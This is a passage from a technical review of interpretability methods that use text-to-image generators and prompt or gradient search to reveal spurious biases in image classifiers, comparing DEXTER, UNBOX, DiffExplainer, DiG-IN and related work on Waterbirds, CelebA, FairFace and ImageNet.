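Two standard datasets have labels for both the class and the misleading cue. Waterbirds consists of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

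Each dataset has four groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which depends mostly on the large groups. On Waterbirds, its accuracy is 97.3% on average but only 62.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures are 94.9% and 47.7%. The groups with low accuracy are the slices that an audit should find.

For these datasets, Carnemolla and colleagues used the version of *DEXTER* that fills a single blank. They ran it four times per class, for 1,000 steps each, and banned the words from earlier runs.

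| Class | Words from *DEXTER* |
|---|---|
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| Blond | woman, person, head, girl |

None of the eight words for Waterbirds names a bird. The classifier has only two classes, so it has to label a picture of the sea either landbird or waterbird, and it evidently tends to pick waterbird. The background alone can therefore decide the label when no bird is in view, although a generated harbor may well include gulls. The 62.6% on the worst group is better evidence than the words of how often the background outweighs a visible bird.

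The list for "blond" is less clear. "Woman" and "girl" name the known bias, but "person" and "head" fit almost every photograph in CelebA. No word on the list refers to hair. The classifier may respond more strongly to women than to blond hair, or the search may have missed a better word. The template could also have influenced the list, since "a picture of a ___" is mostly completed with words for people and things.

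### From words to slices

To test the words, the team followed a procedure that Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, had developed for words from another source. Kim and colleagues start with the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes them, and a program extracts the common keywords. Each keyword $a$ then gets a score,

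$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, \text{wrong}) - \text{sim}(a, \text{correct}),$$

where sim is the average CLIP similarity between the word and the photographs of the class that the classifier got wrong or right. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored close to zero, since all the photographs show birds.

The two methods return opposite words for the same bias. Kim and colleagues found "forest" for waterbirds, because waterbirds in forests are the ones the classifier gets wrong. *DEXTER* found "sea", because the sea raises the waterbird score.

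The words then sort the training photographs in three steps:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns each of the four words for a class into a vector, and the program averages them.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns each training photograph into a vector.
3. The program compares the photograph with the average vectors of both classes. If the photograph is closer to the words of the other class, it goes into the conflicting slice.

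Here is an invented example.

| Photograph | Similarity to landbird words | Similarity to waterbird words | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow in a forest | 0.25 | 0.18 | Usual |
| Sparrow over a lake | 0.19 | 0.24 | Conflicting |
| Duck on a lake | 0.17 | 0.26 | Usual |
| Duck in a forest | 0.24 | 0.19 | Conflicting |

The choice of words affects how well the sorting works. Carnemolla and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. With the words from four separate runs, the scores for the two classes were 0.99 and 0.76, about the same as with the keywords of Kim and colleagues (0.99 and 0.75). When they instead used the five most frequent words from a single run, the second class's score dropped to 0.66.

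### What retraining shows

With the groups in place, the team trained a new classifier with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Instead of the average loss $L$ over all photographs, DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\big[L(x, y; \theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the second row, the groups are the true ones from the dataset's labels.

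| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| DRO with true groups | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DRO with keywords from mistakes (Kim and colleagues) | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| DRO with *DEXTER*'s words | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| DRO with *UNBOX*'s words | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.01 | 90.91 |

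The words from the prompt searches raised the worst group's accuracy by 26 to 44 points, about as much as the true groups did. This is the strongest evidence that the words name a real bias, because words unrelated to the weak groups would not have sorted the photographs into useful groups.

The small differences between the last four rows mean much less. Across runs, results with the true groups had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. Sorting by words can even beat the true groups, which Kim and colleagues attribute to possible errors in the dataset's labels. So near 90%, the test can't distinguish good words from very good ones.

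It is also unclear how much the search adds to what CLIP already does. CLIP can tell a forest from a lake, so an auditor who suspected the background could simply type "land" and "water". Kim and colleagues tried something similar with CLIP itself classifying the birds. Adding the plain names of the backgrounds to CLIP's prompts raised the worst group's accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, while adding their keywords raised it to 61.7%. Specific words can therefore help, and retraining with "land" and "water" would show whether specific words help here too.

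*DEXTER* finds its words without using any photographs, but sorting and retraining require the whole labeled training set. Someone who has that set can do equally well by captioning the classifier's mistakes, without any prompt search. The data-free search is therefore most useful to an outside auditor, who can't retrain the classifier and would have only the words to work with.

### A hint at the start

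For this test, Carnemolla and colleagues started the *UNBOX* search from "a picture of a bird" for Waterbirds and "a picture of a celebrity" for CelebA, instead of "a random object". They argue that an auditor usually knows what a classifier is for, even without a list of its classes. That is reasonable, but the results give little evidence of how well the search would work without the hint.

The method for getting the words also changed. Whenever a generated picture got a high probability for the class, LLaVA, a model that describes images, listed five visual details. The program then ranked the details from the whole search by frequency. The ranking included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

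Frequency is a weaker criterion than activation, because an image generator prompted for a bird will often put it on a branch, whatever the classifier responds to. If 60% of the high-scoring landbird pictures show a branch, this suggests a bias only if the low-scoring pictures show branches less often. Kim and colleagues' score makes this kind of comparison by subtracting the similarity to correctly classified photographs. The same subtraction would be easy to add to *UNBOX*, since its search produces plenty of low-scoring pictures.

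Both datasets are also limited as benchmarks because, as Li and colleagues point out, they use the co-occurrence of labels as a stand-in for a classifier's actual biases. Water and waterbirds go together in the data, for example, but each classifier may use this cue to a different degree. Li and colleagues built 130 test models, each with a parameter that sets how strongly the model depends on an attribute. Some of the dependencies are deliberately unnatural. One suit detector, for instance, responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. Those cases would be a hard test for a search that relies on a language model, because a sensible guess would be wrong. *UNBOX* needs only a model's scores, so it could run on these test models.

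### Reports on age classifiers

The group also deliberately biased classifiers using FairFace, a dataset of more than 100,000 faces balanced across seven ethnic groups. In the DiffExplainer paper, Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to estimate age from photographs in which each age range had its own ethnicity. For example, everyone aged 20 to 29 was East Asian and everyone aged 60 to 69 was White. The images DiffExplainer generated for each age range clearly showed its assigned ethnicity, along with details related to age.

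That bias was as strong as possible, because ethnicity predicted the label perfectly in training and the classifier could have ignored age altogether. The evidence consists of example pictures. A comparison with a classifier trained on balanced data would have been useful.

The *DEXTER* experiment used a milder bias and did include a balanced classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks to tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One had equal numbers of men and women in both classes. The other had too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older one. The team then produced a written report for each class of each network:

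1. *DEXTER* searched with six blanks for up to 5,000 steps and saved 50 pictures that the network assigned to the class.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, described each picture in one sentence.
3. A second instance of the same model read the 50 sentences and the name of the class and wrote the report, which had to end with a verdict on whether the class was biased.

The table summarizes the four reports. The last column is the average rating from 100 online workers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

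| Class and training data | Verdict and remarks on gender | Other problems listed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29, too many men | Possibly biased, slight focus on men | Skin tone, idealized facial features | 4.20 |
| 20–29, balanced | Not biased | None | 3.89 |
| 50–59, too many women | Biased, mostly women | Youthful looks, light skin, serious expressions | 4.10 |
| 50–59, balanced | Not biased | Serious expressions | 3.88 |

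All four verdicts match the training data, which would happen one time in 16 if each were a coin toss. The remarks on gender also get the direction of the bias right in both biased cases. For the younger class, however, the gender bias is listed last, in cautious wording, after two problems that the team had not created.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because each question told the workers how the team had trained the classifier before asking whether the text correctly identified the presence or absence of gender bias. A worker who already knows about the surplus of men only has to find a sentence that mentions men. It would be more informative to give workers the reports without the training details and ask which classifier each one describes.

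GPT-4 rated the reports with the same instructions and gave them an average of 4.48, compared with the workers' 4.01. The team concluded that the ratings were statistically equivalent, but the gap of 0.47 is barely inside their equivalence margin of 0.5. GPT-4 also had the right answer, so its ratings are not an independent check.

The team also compared its reports with ones that a language model wrote from real training photographs. The pairs scored 0.85 to 0.92 on a measure of similarity in meaning. But the same model wrote both reports in each pair, following the same outline and covering the same age group, so even reports on differently trained classifiers might score high. Comparing a report on the biased classifier with one based on balanced photographs would give a baseline.

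### What a false-positive rate would require

The four reports contain eight claims. Two are correct remarks on gender, and the other six (75%) name problems that nobody had injected.

These six claims could be true, since a network can pick up a bias that no one intended. But Stable Diffusion may have drawn mostly people with certain skin tones, in which case a claim about skin tone would be true only of the generator. The instructions to the captioning model probably contributed too, because they asked it to describe ethnicity and age whenever a picture showed a person. A report writer given 50 sentences that mention skin tone is likely to comment on it, whatever the classifier does.

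Real photographs could settle whether the classifier has a skin-tone bias. FairFace labels the ethnicity of each face, so the team could compare the classifier's accuracy across ethnic groups within the same age range. Testing claims about facial expressions would require new labels or edited photographs.

*DEXTER*'s false-positive rate would be the share of absent biases that its reports claim. To measure it, researchers would have to list possible biases in advance, establish which ones are absent from each classifier, and count how many of those the reports claim. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) takes a similar approach to a related problem, finding groups of images on which a model does badly. It defines a discovery rate, the fraction of the true weak groups that a method's findings cover, and a corresponding false discovery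 rate. Both rates require knowing the true weak groups, which are generally unknown for a model trained on an arbitrary dataset.

The number of classifiers also matters. Neither report on the balanced network claimed a gender bias. If we treat the two reports as independent trials, zero false alarms out of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, because $0.22^2 \approx 0.05$. With no false alarms across 30 balanced classifiers, the upper limit would fall to about 10%.

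Without such a rate, verdicts on ordinary classifiers are hard to interpret. The same report procedure marked "baseball player" as biased in all four ImageNet classifiers the team examined, "lion" as unbiased in all four, and "jeep" as biased in a standard ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. These verdicts match the human labels in *Salient ImageNet* for the robust network, but those labels don't cover the other three. Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether details from the reports raise the activation score, but a higher score shows only that a detail affects the classifier, not that the detail is a bias.

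### Looking for errors directly

Maximizing a class score finds pictures that score highly, but someone then has to judge whether the features that raise the score also cause mistakes. Other groups have used text-to-image models to search for mistakes directly. They prompt for pictures of a known object in many settings and record when the classifier misidentifies it.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) build prompts by filling a fixed sentence template with values of properties that a person has listed. For minivans, the properties were viewpoint, size, color, weather and background. Using every combination would give 18,720 prompts, so they tested 1,230 that together covered every combination of values for any three properties. Stable Diffusion drew 16 pictures per prompt, and their method, PromptAttack,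 ranked the prompts by the classifier's median probability for the correct class or for a particular wrong one. Using the median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from deciding the result.

Metzen and colleagues also tested the method on errors they had injected. They built a classifier from CLIP that separates cars from trucks, and altered it to mistake cars with a particular combination of color, background and type for trucks. They made 20 such versions and checked how high PromptAttack ranked the right combination among 100. With 16 or more pictures per prompt, the ranking was close to ideal. The result depended on the generator: version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion did far better than two later versions, apparently because it followed the prompts more faithfully. This is a cleaner test than the FairFace reports, because each injected error has one right answer to check the ranking against.

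A vision transformer, one of several ordinary ImageNet classifiers tested, labeled 300 of 1,000 pictures generated from the template "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as snowplows. Changing only one property at a time did not mislead it. An older network, VGG16, made the same mistake on 25% of the pictures, and a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, on only 1%. ConvNeXt-B's success suggests that the pictures do show minivans. In a separate search over descriptions of people, an image classifier assigned up to 25% of the pictures from some demographic subgroups to the class "ape".

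Metzen and colleagues then found 16 real photographs that matched the minivan description. The classifiers labeled between six and eight of them as snowplows. ConvNeXt-B got six wrong, an error rate of 38%, compared with 1% on generated pictures. The sample is small, but it shows that a low error rate on generated pictures does not guarantee a low rate on real ones.

The template covers only the properties its author thought of, and the generator can still cause a false alarm by drawing something other than a minivan. Metzen and colleagues see no reliable way to catch all these false alarms without a person or some other source of correct labels.

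Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, avoid the fixed list by generating many pictures of an object, captioning the ones that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, and using each caption as a new prompt to see whether the error rate rises. The classifier labelled 0.0014% of fly pictures as "bee". When the prompt put the fly on a flower, this rose to 0.72%, about 500 times as often. With another generator, DALL·E 2, the classifier also labelled nine of 30 flies on flowers as bees, compared with none of 30 without the flower. Among 30 real photographs from an image search, the number rose from zero to two.

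This bears on DiffExplainer's finding that flowers activate the class "bee" in CaffeNet. Kim and colleagues found the same association in a classifier built from CLIP, which labeled ants on flowers as bees. Neither group tested CaffeNet, but the link between flowers and bees clearly isn't an artifact of DiffExplainer's search. The link may still be weaker than the pictures of flowers without bees suggest. Even with a flower in the prompt, the ResNet-50 labeled fewer than 1% of the generated flies as bees. The rate is probably higher for real photographs, since the classifier misclassified 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set but only 0.48% of the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues also warn that their search can find failures but can't show that a classifier has no others.

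## How does gradient-guided image synthesis do the same job?

The error searches by Metzen, Wiles and their colleagues can find only images that a sentence can describe. Gradient-guided image synthesis removes that limit by using the classifier's gradient to adjust the image, or the generator's latent variables, without requiring a readable prompt. The main example is DiG-IN, which Augustin and colleagues developed at the University of Tübingen, independently of the Catania group.

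### Three inputs to adjust

DiG-IN runs Stable Diffusion with DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so backpropagation can compute how to change each of the generator's inputs. The search adjusts three:

1. The starting noise $z_T$.
2. The conditioning $C_t$. This is the text encoder's output, a set of vectors that the denoising network normally reuses at every step. DiG-IN keeps a separate copy for each step $t$.
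3. The null-text $\varnothing_t$, which is the text encoder's output for an empty prompt, again with a separate copy for each step.

The null-text matters because of classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making a picture follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the denoising network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with the empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

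$$\hat\epsilon_t = \epsilon(z_t, C_t) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, C_t) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing_t)\big].$$

Augustin and colleagues set $w$ to 3. Changing $C_t$ alters what the picture moves toward, and changing $\varnothing_t$ alters what it moves away from. The search then solves

$$\min_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} L\Big(D\big(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big)\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the clean grid at the end of the denoising steps, $D$ is the decoder and $L$ is any loss that the classifier can compute from a picture.

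DiffExplainer feeds its soft prompt into the text encoder and keeps it the same for all steps. DiG-IN changes the encoder's output, so it may end with vectors that no text, or even soft prompt, would produce.

Backpropagation through 25 denoising passes needs more memory than a graphics processor has. Pennisi and colleagues got around this with a generator that takes fewer passes. DiG-IN instead uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during backpropagation. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computing time.

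### Setting two classifiers against each other

To visualize a hidden unit, DiG-IN maximizes the unit's response, as DiffExplainer and *DEXTER* do. It also has an objective that none of the Catania papers uses. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a class $y$, it maximizes the difference

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x).$$

This invented example for the class "wooden spoon" shows why that helps.

| Picture | Probability from $f$ | Probability from $g$ | Difference |
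|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoon | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Metal spoon on a wooden table | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Maximizing the difference between the scores from $f$ and $g$ leads to the metal spoon, because $g$ stands in for a correct label. Maximizing the score from $f$ alone would produce an ordinary wooden spoon and reveal nothing. A prompt search could also maximize the difference.

Augustin and colleagues started each run from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. In one experiment, $f$ was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which picks the class whose name has the text encoding closest to the encoding of the picture. The second classifier, ConvNeXt-B, had learned the ImageNet classes from labeled photographs. The search found four kinds of picture that CLIP gets wrong:

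| What the picture shows | CLIP's label |
|---|---|
| A waffle | Waffle iron |
| A stone arch bridge | Steel arch bridge |
| A spoon on a wooden table | Wooden spoon |
| The words "space bar" in front of outer space | Space bar |

In each case, part of the class name, or its words taken separately, was enough. The same errors appeared when a vision transformer replaced ConvNeXt-B, so they are CLIP's errors and don't depend on the comparison model.

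Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder for its prompts, so it may misinterpret a class name in the same way as the classifier. That would make these errors easy to find, so checking them on real images matters more. The team searched LAION-5B, a large set of web images, with queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". They found many real images that produced the same error for "steel arch bridge" and "wooden spoon", but only a few suitable images for "space bar". For "waffle iron", ConvNeXt-B also misclassified some of the real waffles.

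The retrieval tool ranks images with CLIP, so it may favor images that a CLIP classifier confuses. The evidence from ImageNet doesn't have this weakness. CLIP labeled seven of the 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges. The team also made the smallest possible edits to images of misclassified bridges until CLIP labeled them "viaduct". The edits mainly changed the shape of the arch, which suggests that CLIP uses this shape to separate the two classes.

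Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't show which is right. In a comparison of ConvNeXt-B with a vision transformer, the search produced images of empty wine glasses that one model labeled "goblet" and the other "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong.

Another experiment compared a robust vision transformer with a standard one. When the search raised the robust network's score and lowered the standard network's, objects kept their shape but turned smooth and cartoon-like. The reverse search added texture and changed the objects' shapes. This agrees with earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape. However, the standard network's confidence fell to zero, which can also happen when pixel changes are too small to see, so the cartoon look may explain only part of the drop. Showing the same pictures to other standard classifiers would help separate the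 two causes.

### How text enters the runs for hidden units

The runs for hidden units also need a starting prompt, and DiG-IN takes it from photographs:

1. The program finds the five training photographs that activate the unit most.
2. CogAgent, a model that reads images and text, lists the most important objects in them.
3. Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the object's name.
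4. The object whose pictures activate the unit most on average supplies the initial conditioning.

Words only set the starting point of the search, and the training photographs determine which words are candidates. The gradient then updates the vectors, and nothing keeps them close to a word. These runs therefore need training photographs, whereas DiffExplainer finds its images without any photographs.

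In one ImageNet classifier, the search produced pictures of water for four different units. Each unit responded strongly to its own kind of water and weakly to the pictures made for the other three. For some of these units, CogAgent's best word was "water". Pictures from that prompt alone activated them far less than the best training photographs did, but pictures from the search activated them more. Other units separated piles of red sand from larger chunks, or withered leaves from green ones.

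Augustin and colleagues do not claim to list everything a unit responds to. They show one concept per unit, and starting from a different object could lead to a different concept.

### Sand and the fiddler crab

The result for "fiddler crab" comes from a different procedure, which starts from a real photograph instead of a prompt. The program first finds a starting noise and null-text vectors that make the generator reproduce the photograph $\hat{x}$. A segmentation model outlines the crab, giving a mask $S$ that is 1 on the crab and 0 elsewhere. The search then maximizes

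$$f_u(x) - w_d\,\lVert S \odot (x - \hat{x})\rVert^2,$$

where $f_u$ is the unit's response and $w_d$ sets how strongly the penalty protects the crab. (The full objective has a second penalty of the same form on the compressed grid.) To see what happens without the feature, the program minimizes the response under the same penalty.

Maximizing a unit that *Salient ImageNet* labels spurious strengthened the sandy background, and minimizing it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically even though the crab barely changed, which makes this better evidence about the effect of the sand than a high-scoring prompt would be. The feature attack that Singla and Feizi used on the same kind of unit produced higher responses, but mostly through artificial patterns, and it usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class.

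The team also measured this for eight units, using heatmaps of where each unit responds in the edited picture. For the four units labeled spurious, 77% to 86% of the heatmap lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four core units. The penalty pushes any change into the background for all eight units, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the percentages.

A related experiment started with photographs of other classes. In a picture of a fireboat, raising one component of the evidence for "great white shark" changed the surface of the water. The classifier then labeled the picture "great white shark", although the fireboat was still visible and no shark had appeared.

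### The argument over prompts

Augustin and colleagues argue that finding a prompt that works is as hard as explaining a unit, because the researcher doesn't yet have a description of the concept that activates it. They made this argument before DiffExplainer appeared, against methods that fill in fixed templates. It has less force against a search that finds the prompt automatically.

They also object that text is often too imprecise to steer a generator, and the units for different kinds of water support this. "Water" correctly described all of those units but didn't distinguish them.

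The Catania group replies that someone still has to say what a picture shows. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues write that images from activation maximization are "often difficult to interpret semantically", and that this is partly why the field moved to other methods. *UNBOX* makes the same complaint about feature visualization and heatmaps.

DiG-IN's own results support this. The words "sand" and "dry grass" came from people looking at the pictures. To check the CLIP errors against real images, the team had to describe each error in a text query. A few words describe each of these four failures, although the paper presents DiG-IN as a way to find failures that no text describes. A prompt search with the same disagreement objective could have found them.

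A captioning model can also describe the picture after the search. But the description needs its own test, as the low scores for captions of DiffExplainer's images showed. The words from *DEXTER* have already passed a test of this kind, because its search scored pictures made from those words.

### How much freedom each search has

*DEXTER* fills six blanks with tokens from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522. That allows $30{,}522^6$ prompts, or about $8 \times 10^{26}$, and choosing one takes $6 \times \log_2 30{,}522 \approx 89$ bits. Both true figures are lower because some tokens have no match in CLIP's vocabulary. The other searches adjust continuous numbers.

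| What the search can choose | Size |
|---|---|
| Six words (*DEXTER*) | At most about 89 bits |
| One soft-prompt vector (DiffExplainer) | 768 numbers |
| Starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16,384 numbers |
| Conditioning and null-text in DiG-IN, all 25 steps | About 3 million numbers |

The starting noise has four numbers at each position of a 64 by 64 grid. In the last row, each set of vectors has 768 numbers for each of the 77 tokens in a Stable Diffusion prompt. Two sets for each of 25 steps make $2 \times 25 \times 77 \times 768 = 2{,}956{,}800$ numbers. A finished color picture of 512 by 512 pixels has only 786,432.

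Bits and continuous numbers are not directly comparable, because many different values give pictures that look the same. But even if each number had only two useful values, one soft vector could carry 768 bits and the starting noise could carry 16,384.

The last row still overstates DiG-IN's freedom in practice. A disagreement run takes only 15 optimization steps, and its optimizer, Adam, moves each number by at most roughly the step size at each step. The step size for the starting noise is 0.00025, so each number moves by no more than about 0.004 over the run, compared with a standard deviation of 1. The step size for the text vectors is 100 times larger, so their numbers can move by about 0.4. The search therefore stays close to its first picture, which is another reason why the starting prompt matters. *DEXTER* has far fewer possible results, but it runs for thousands of steps and can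 jump from one subject to another.

DiG-IN also differs in that it returns a single picture, made with vectors fitted to one starting noise. That picture could be a fluke, like the invented wooden bench. Reusing the optimized vectors with new noise would show whether the result depends on the original noise.

### Detail that activates a unit without meaning

A search with more freedom can show a texture that has no name, or the exact kind of water that most strongly activates a unit. It can also add adversarial detail, fine patterns that strongly activate the unit but are meaningless to a person. Searches over raw pixels produce almost only these patterns. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that DiG-IN's search has the same form as an adversarial attack, and they rely on two protections against adversarial detail.

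The first is the generator. The denoising steps tend to remove patterns that don't occur in natural images, and earlier work had already used diffusion models to clean adversarial changes out of pictures. The second is augmentation. Instead of scoring the whole picture once, DiG-IN cuts 16 random crops from it, adds a little noise to each and averages the loss:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \ell\big(\text{crop}_i(x) + \eta_i\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

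where $\ell$ is the loss for one crop and $\sigma$ is 0.05 in the disagreement runs. Adversarial patterns often depend on exact pixel positions and values, so cropping and noise disrupt them, while sand still looks like sand. In an example that turns a house finch into a goldfinch, the gradient without augmentation was scattered noise that missed the bird. Averaging over crops concentrated it on the bird. With much stronger noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), the gradient became too coarse to use.

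These protections reduce the problem, but the results for the water units do not show that they eliminate it. The synthesized pictures may produce higher responses than the best training photographs because they show a purer example of the concept, or because they contain hidden detail. The weak responses from the other three units don't settle this, since adversarial detail designed for one unit would probably not activate the others. Real photographs of each kind of water would be better evidence if they produced the same differences between the units.

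Restricting the search more tightly also has a drawback, because the generator then determines more of the picture. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of activation maximization, warns that a powerful image prior raises the risk of misleading pictures.

### Newer methods, and the one direct comparison

Methods from 2025 and 2026 continue to work without prompts. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) takes one photograph and generates a picture intended to produce the same responses in a whole layer of a network. The method runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean picture, measures how far that picture's responses are from the photograph's, and adjusts the noise estimate to reduce the distance. It repeats each of the first five steps 1,000 times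 because these steps fix the layout.

For each photograph, they kept the picture from the run whose responses came closest to the target. Some of these pictures were still poor. One showed a wolf with broken anatomy, and another showed a gray fox that people could not recognize. They also dropped an earlier method's direct pixel optimization because it often corrupted the picture.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies gradient ascent to the compressed grid, but it visualizes features inside a diffusion model instead of a classifier. It also starts from a prepared picture and adds several penalties to control the result.

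The method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2026 also steers each denoising step. It estimates the clean picture $\hat{x}_0$ and moves the noisy one in the direction that raises the response:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} f(\hat{x}_0),$$

where $x'_{i-1}$ is the generator's ordinary next step, $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. The program switches the steering off when the response passes a set limit, which keeps extreme responses from taking over. The generator had learned from ImageNet pictures without any text, so words play no part.

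A researcher can also generate images that produce a moderate response instead of the maximum. For one feature, images with lower responses showed the green surface and lines of a tennis court, and images with higher responses showed a tennis ball. Searching only for the maximum would have missed the court.

The generator still influences the result. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a generator trained only on faces, one image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, although another hardly changed.

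Among these papers, the only direct comparisons of gradient guidance with prompt search are in their tests on DINOv3. In the test on 100 features, each of the four human raters gave the guided pictures a higher average score for clarity than DiffExplainer's. Their method was also faster, taking 96 seconds per picture against DiffExplainer's 217, and used about half the memory.

But clearer pictures barely increased agreement about what they showed. The raters and two AI models wrote short descriptions, and the study measured how much these varied in CLIP's text encoding. The variance was 0.25 for the guided pictures and 0.26 for DiffExplainer's. This supports the Catania group's reply, since people who find a picture clear may still describe it differently.

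Zhou and colleagues also tried *DEXTER* on one feature. The strongest response it produced was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. The researchers attribute this to the limits of real words, but they also summarize the same feature as "wing-like", so the search may simply have missed the word "wing". Measuring the feature's response to pictures generated from "a picture of a wing" would show whether the vocabulary or the search was the problem.

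These results don't show which approach explains a classifier better. The tests used features from a sparse autoencoder, not single units. When GPT-5.4 rated guided pictures from 1 to 4, 74% of these features scored above 2.5, compared with 28% of single units. Zhou and colleagues tested no class units and left out DiG-IN. Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN's unit pictures with training photographs and pictures from plain prompts. A direct test would run DiG-IN and a prompt search on the same classifier with the same generator, then measure its responses to the resulting pictures and to matching real photographs.

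## How far does language decide what the search finds?

When *DEXTER* returns "lake" for waterbirds, the classifier's scores and gradients have guided the search, but the word came from BERT, the researchers wrote the sentence around it, and Stable Diffusion drew the lake. A bias from any of these three can end up in the explanation and look like a bias of the classifier.

The language prior is the bias that the vocabulary, the prompt template and the language models introduce into which explanations the search can find. The generator prior is the bias that the generator's training introduces into which images a prompt produces. The search needs some prior, because without one it ends in unrecognizable patterns, as the raw-pixel methods do. The priors become a problem when the search would return much the same words for a classifier that works differently.

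### Where the priors enter

| Part | What it favors | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Things that fit after "a picture of a" | *DEXTER* |
| Vocabulary | Single tokens that BERT and CLIP share | *DEXTER* |
| Language model that proposes words | Common phrases and concrete scenes | *DEXTER*, *UNBOX* |
| Text encoder | Meanings that captions often express | All three methods |
| Generator | Photographic scenes with their usual surroundings | All three methods |
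| Captioner | Details that people tend to mention | *DEXTER*'s reports, *UNBOX* on Waterbirds |

The phrase "a picture of a" needs a countable noun after it, so "snow", "water" and "striped" don't fit. *DEXTER*'s words for the waterbird class were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", but not "water", which *UNBOX* found without such a template. Grammar makes some words unlikely before the classifier has scored anything, but it doesn't rule them out, since *DEXTER* found "seas", which doesn't fit after "a" either.

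The longer template has six one-token blanks separated by "with" and "and", so it can produce "a golf with ball" but not "a golf ball". Eleven of the 30 class names in the *DEXTER* experiments have two words, so for those classes the search can't return the name as a phrase even if it would score best.

BERT's word probabilities affect every draw, because Gumbel-softmax draws each word with exactly the probability assigned to it. If BERT gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000 throughout a search of 2,000 steps, the search has an 86% chance of drawing it at least once. At 1 in 100,000, the chance falls to 2%. The pseudo-labels can reward only words that the search has already drawn. The classifier's gradient can in principle raise the probability of a word that has never been drawn, but searches that relied on the gradient alone did badly.

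*UNBOX* has no blanks to fill in, but its instructions favor objects. The phrase that opens each search asks for "a single, centered subject on a plain background with even lighting", which steers the first attempts away from backgrounds, where many spurious features are. Later, when the score stalls, the instructions tell the feedback agent to try another subject, setting or action. They don't suggest changing a texture or pattern, such as trying a finer grain or a different leaf pattern. The final list also keeps only single words that mean something alone, so a texture that takes a phrase to describe is split into separate words.

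The text encoder and the generator determine what images a word produces. Augustin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew a human when asked for a "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, because it doesn't associate the word with a dog. A prompt search would score "Clumber" on pictures of people and discard it, even if the classifier recognizes the breed well.

### What a captioner leaves out

Some evidence on captioners comes from outside prompt search. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can describe the features that sparse autoencoders find in image networks. They divided each photograph into a four-by-four grid of squares, and LLaVA, the kind of captioner that *UNBOX* uses on Waterbirds, described every square. A Gemma language model read the captions of five photographs and a feature's response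 in each square, then named the feature. Given that name and the captions of ten other photographs, the same model predicted the feature's response in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

In one setup, the average score was 0.35, but it fell to −0.01 when the team shuffled the captions. So the captions carried information about the features, and the language model could not have reached 0.35 by guessing what such features usually are.

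The explanations were still vague. Most of their recurring terms were generic, even though the instructions had asked the captioner for texture, shapes and colors. Chiaburu and colleagues warn that captioning may discard visual information, so a low score doesn't prove that the feature itself is hard to interpret. *DEXTER*'s reports probably lose at least as much visual information, because its captioner has to fit a whole picture into one sentence and is asked for key attributes with no mention of texture.

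### Concepts against textures

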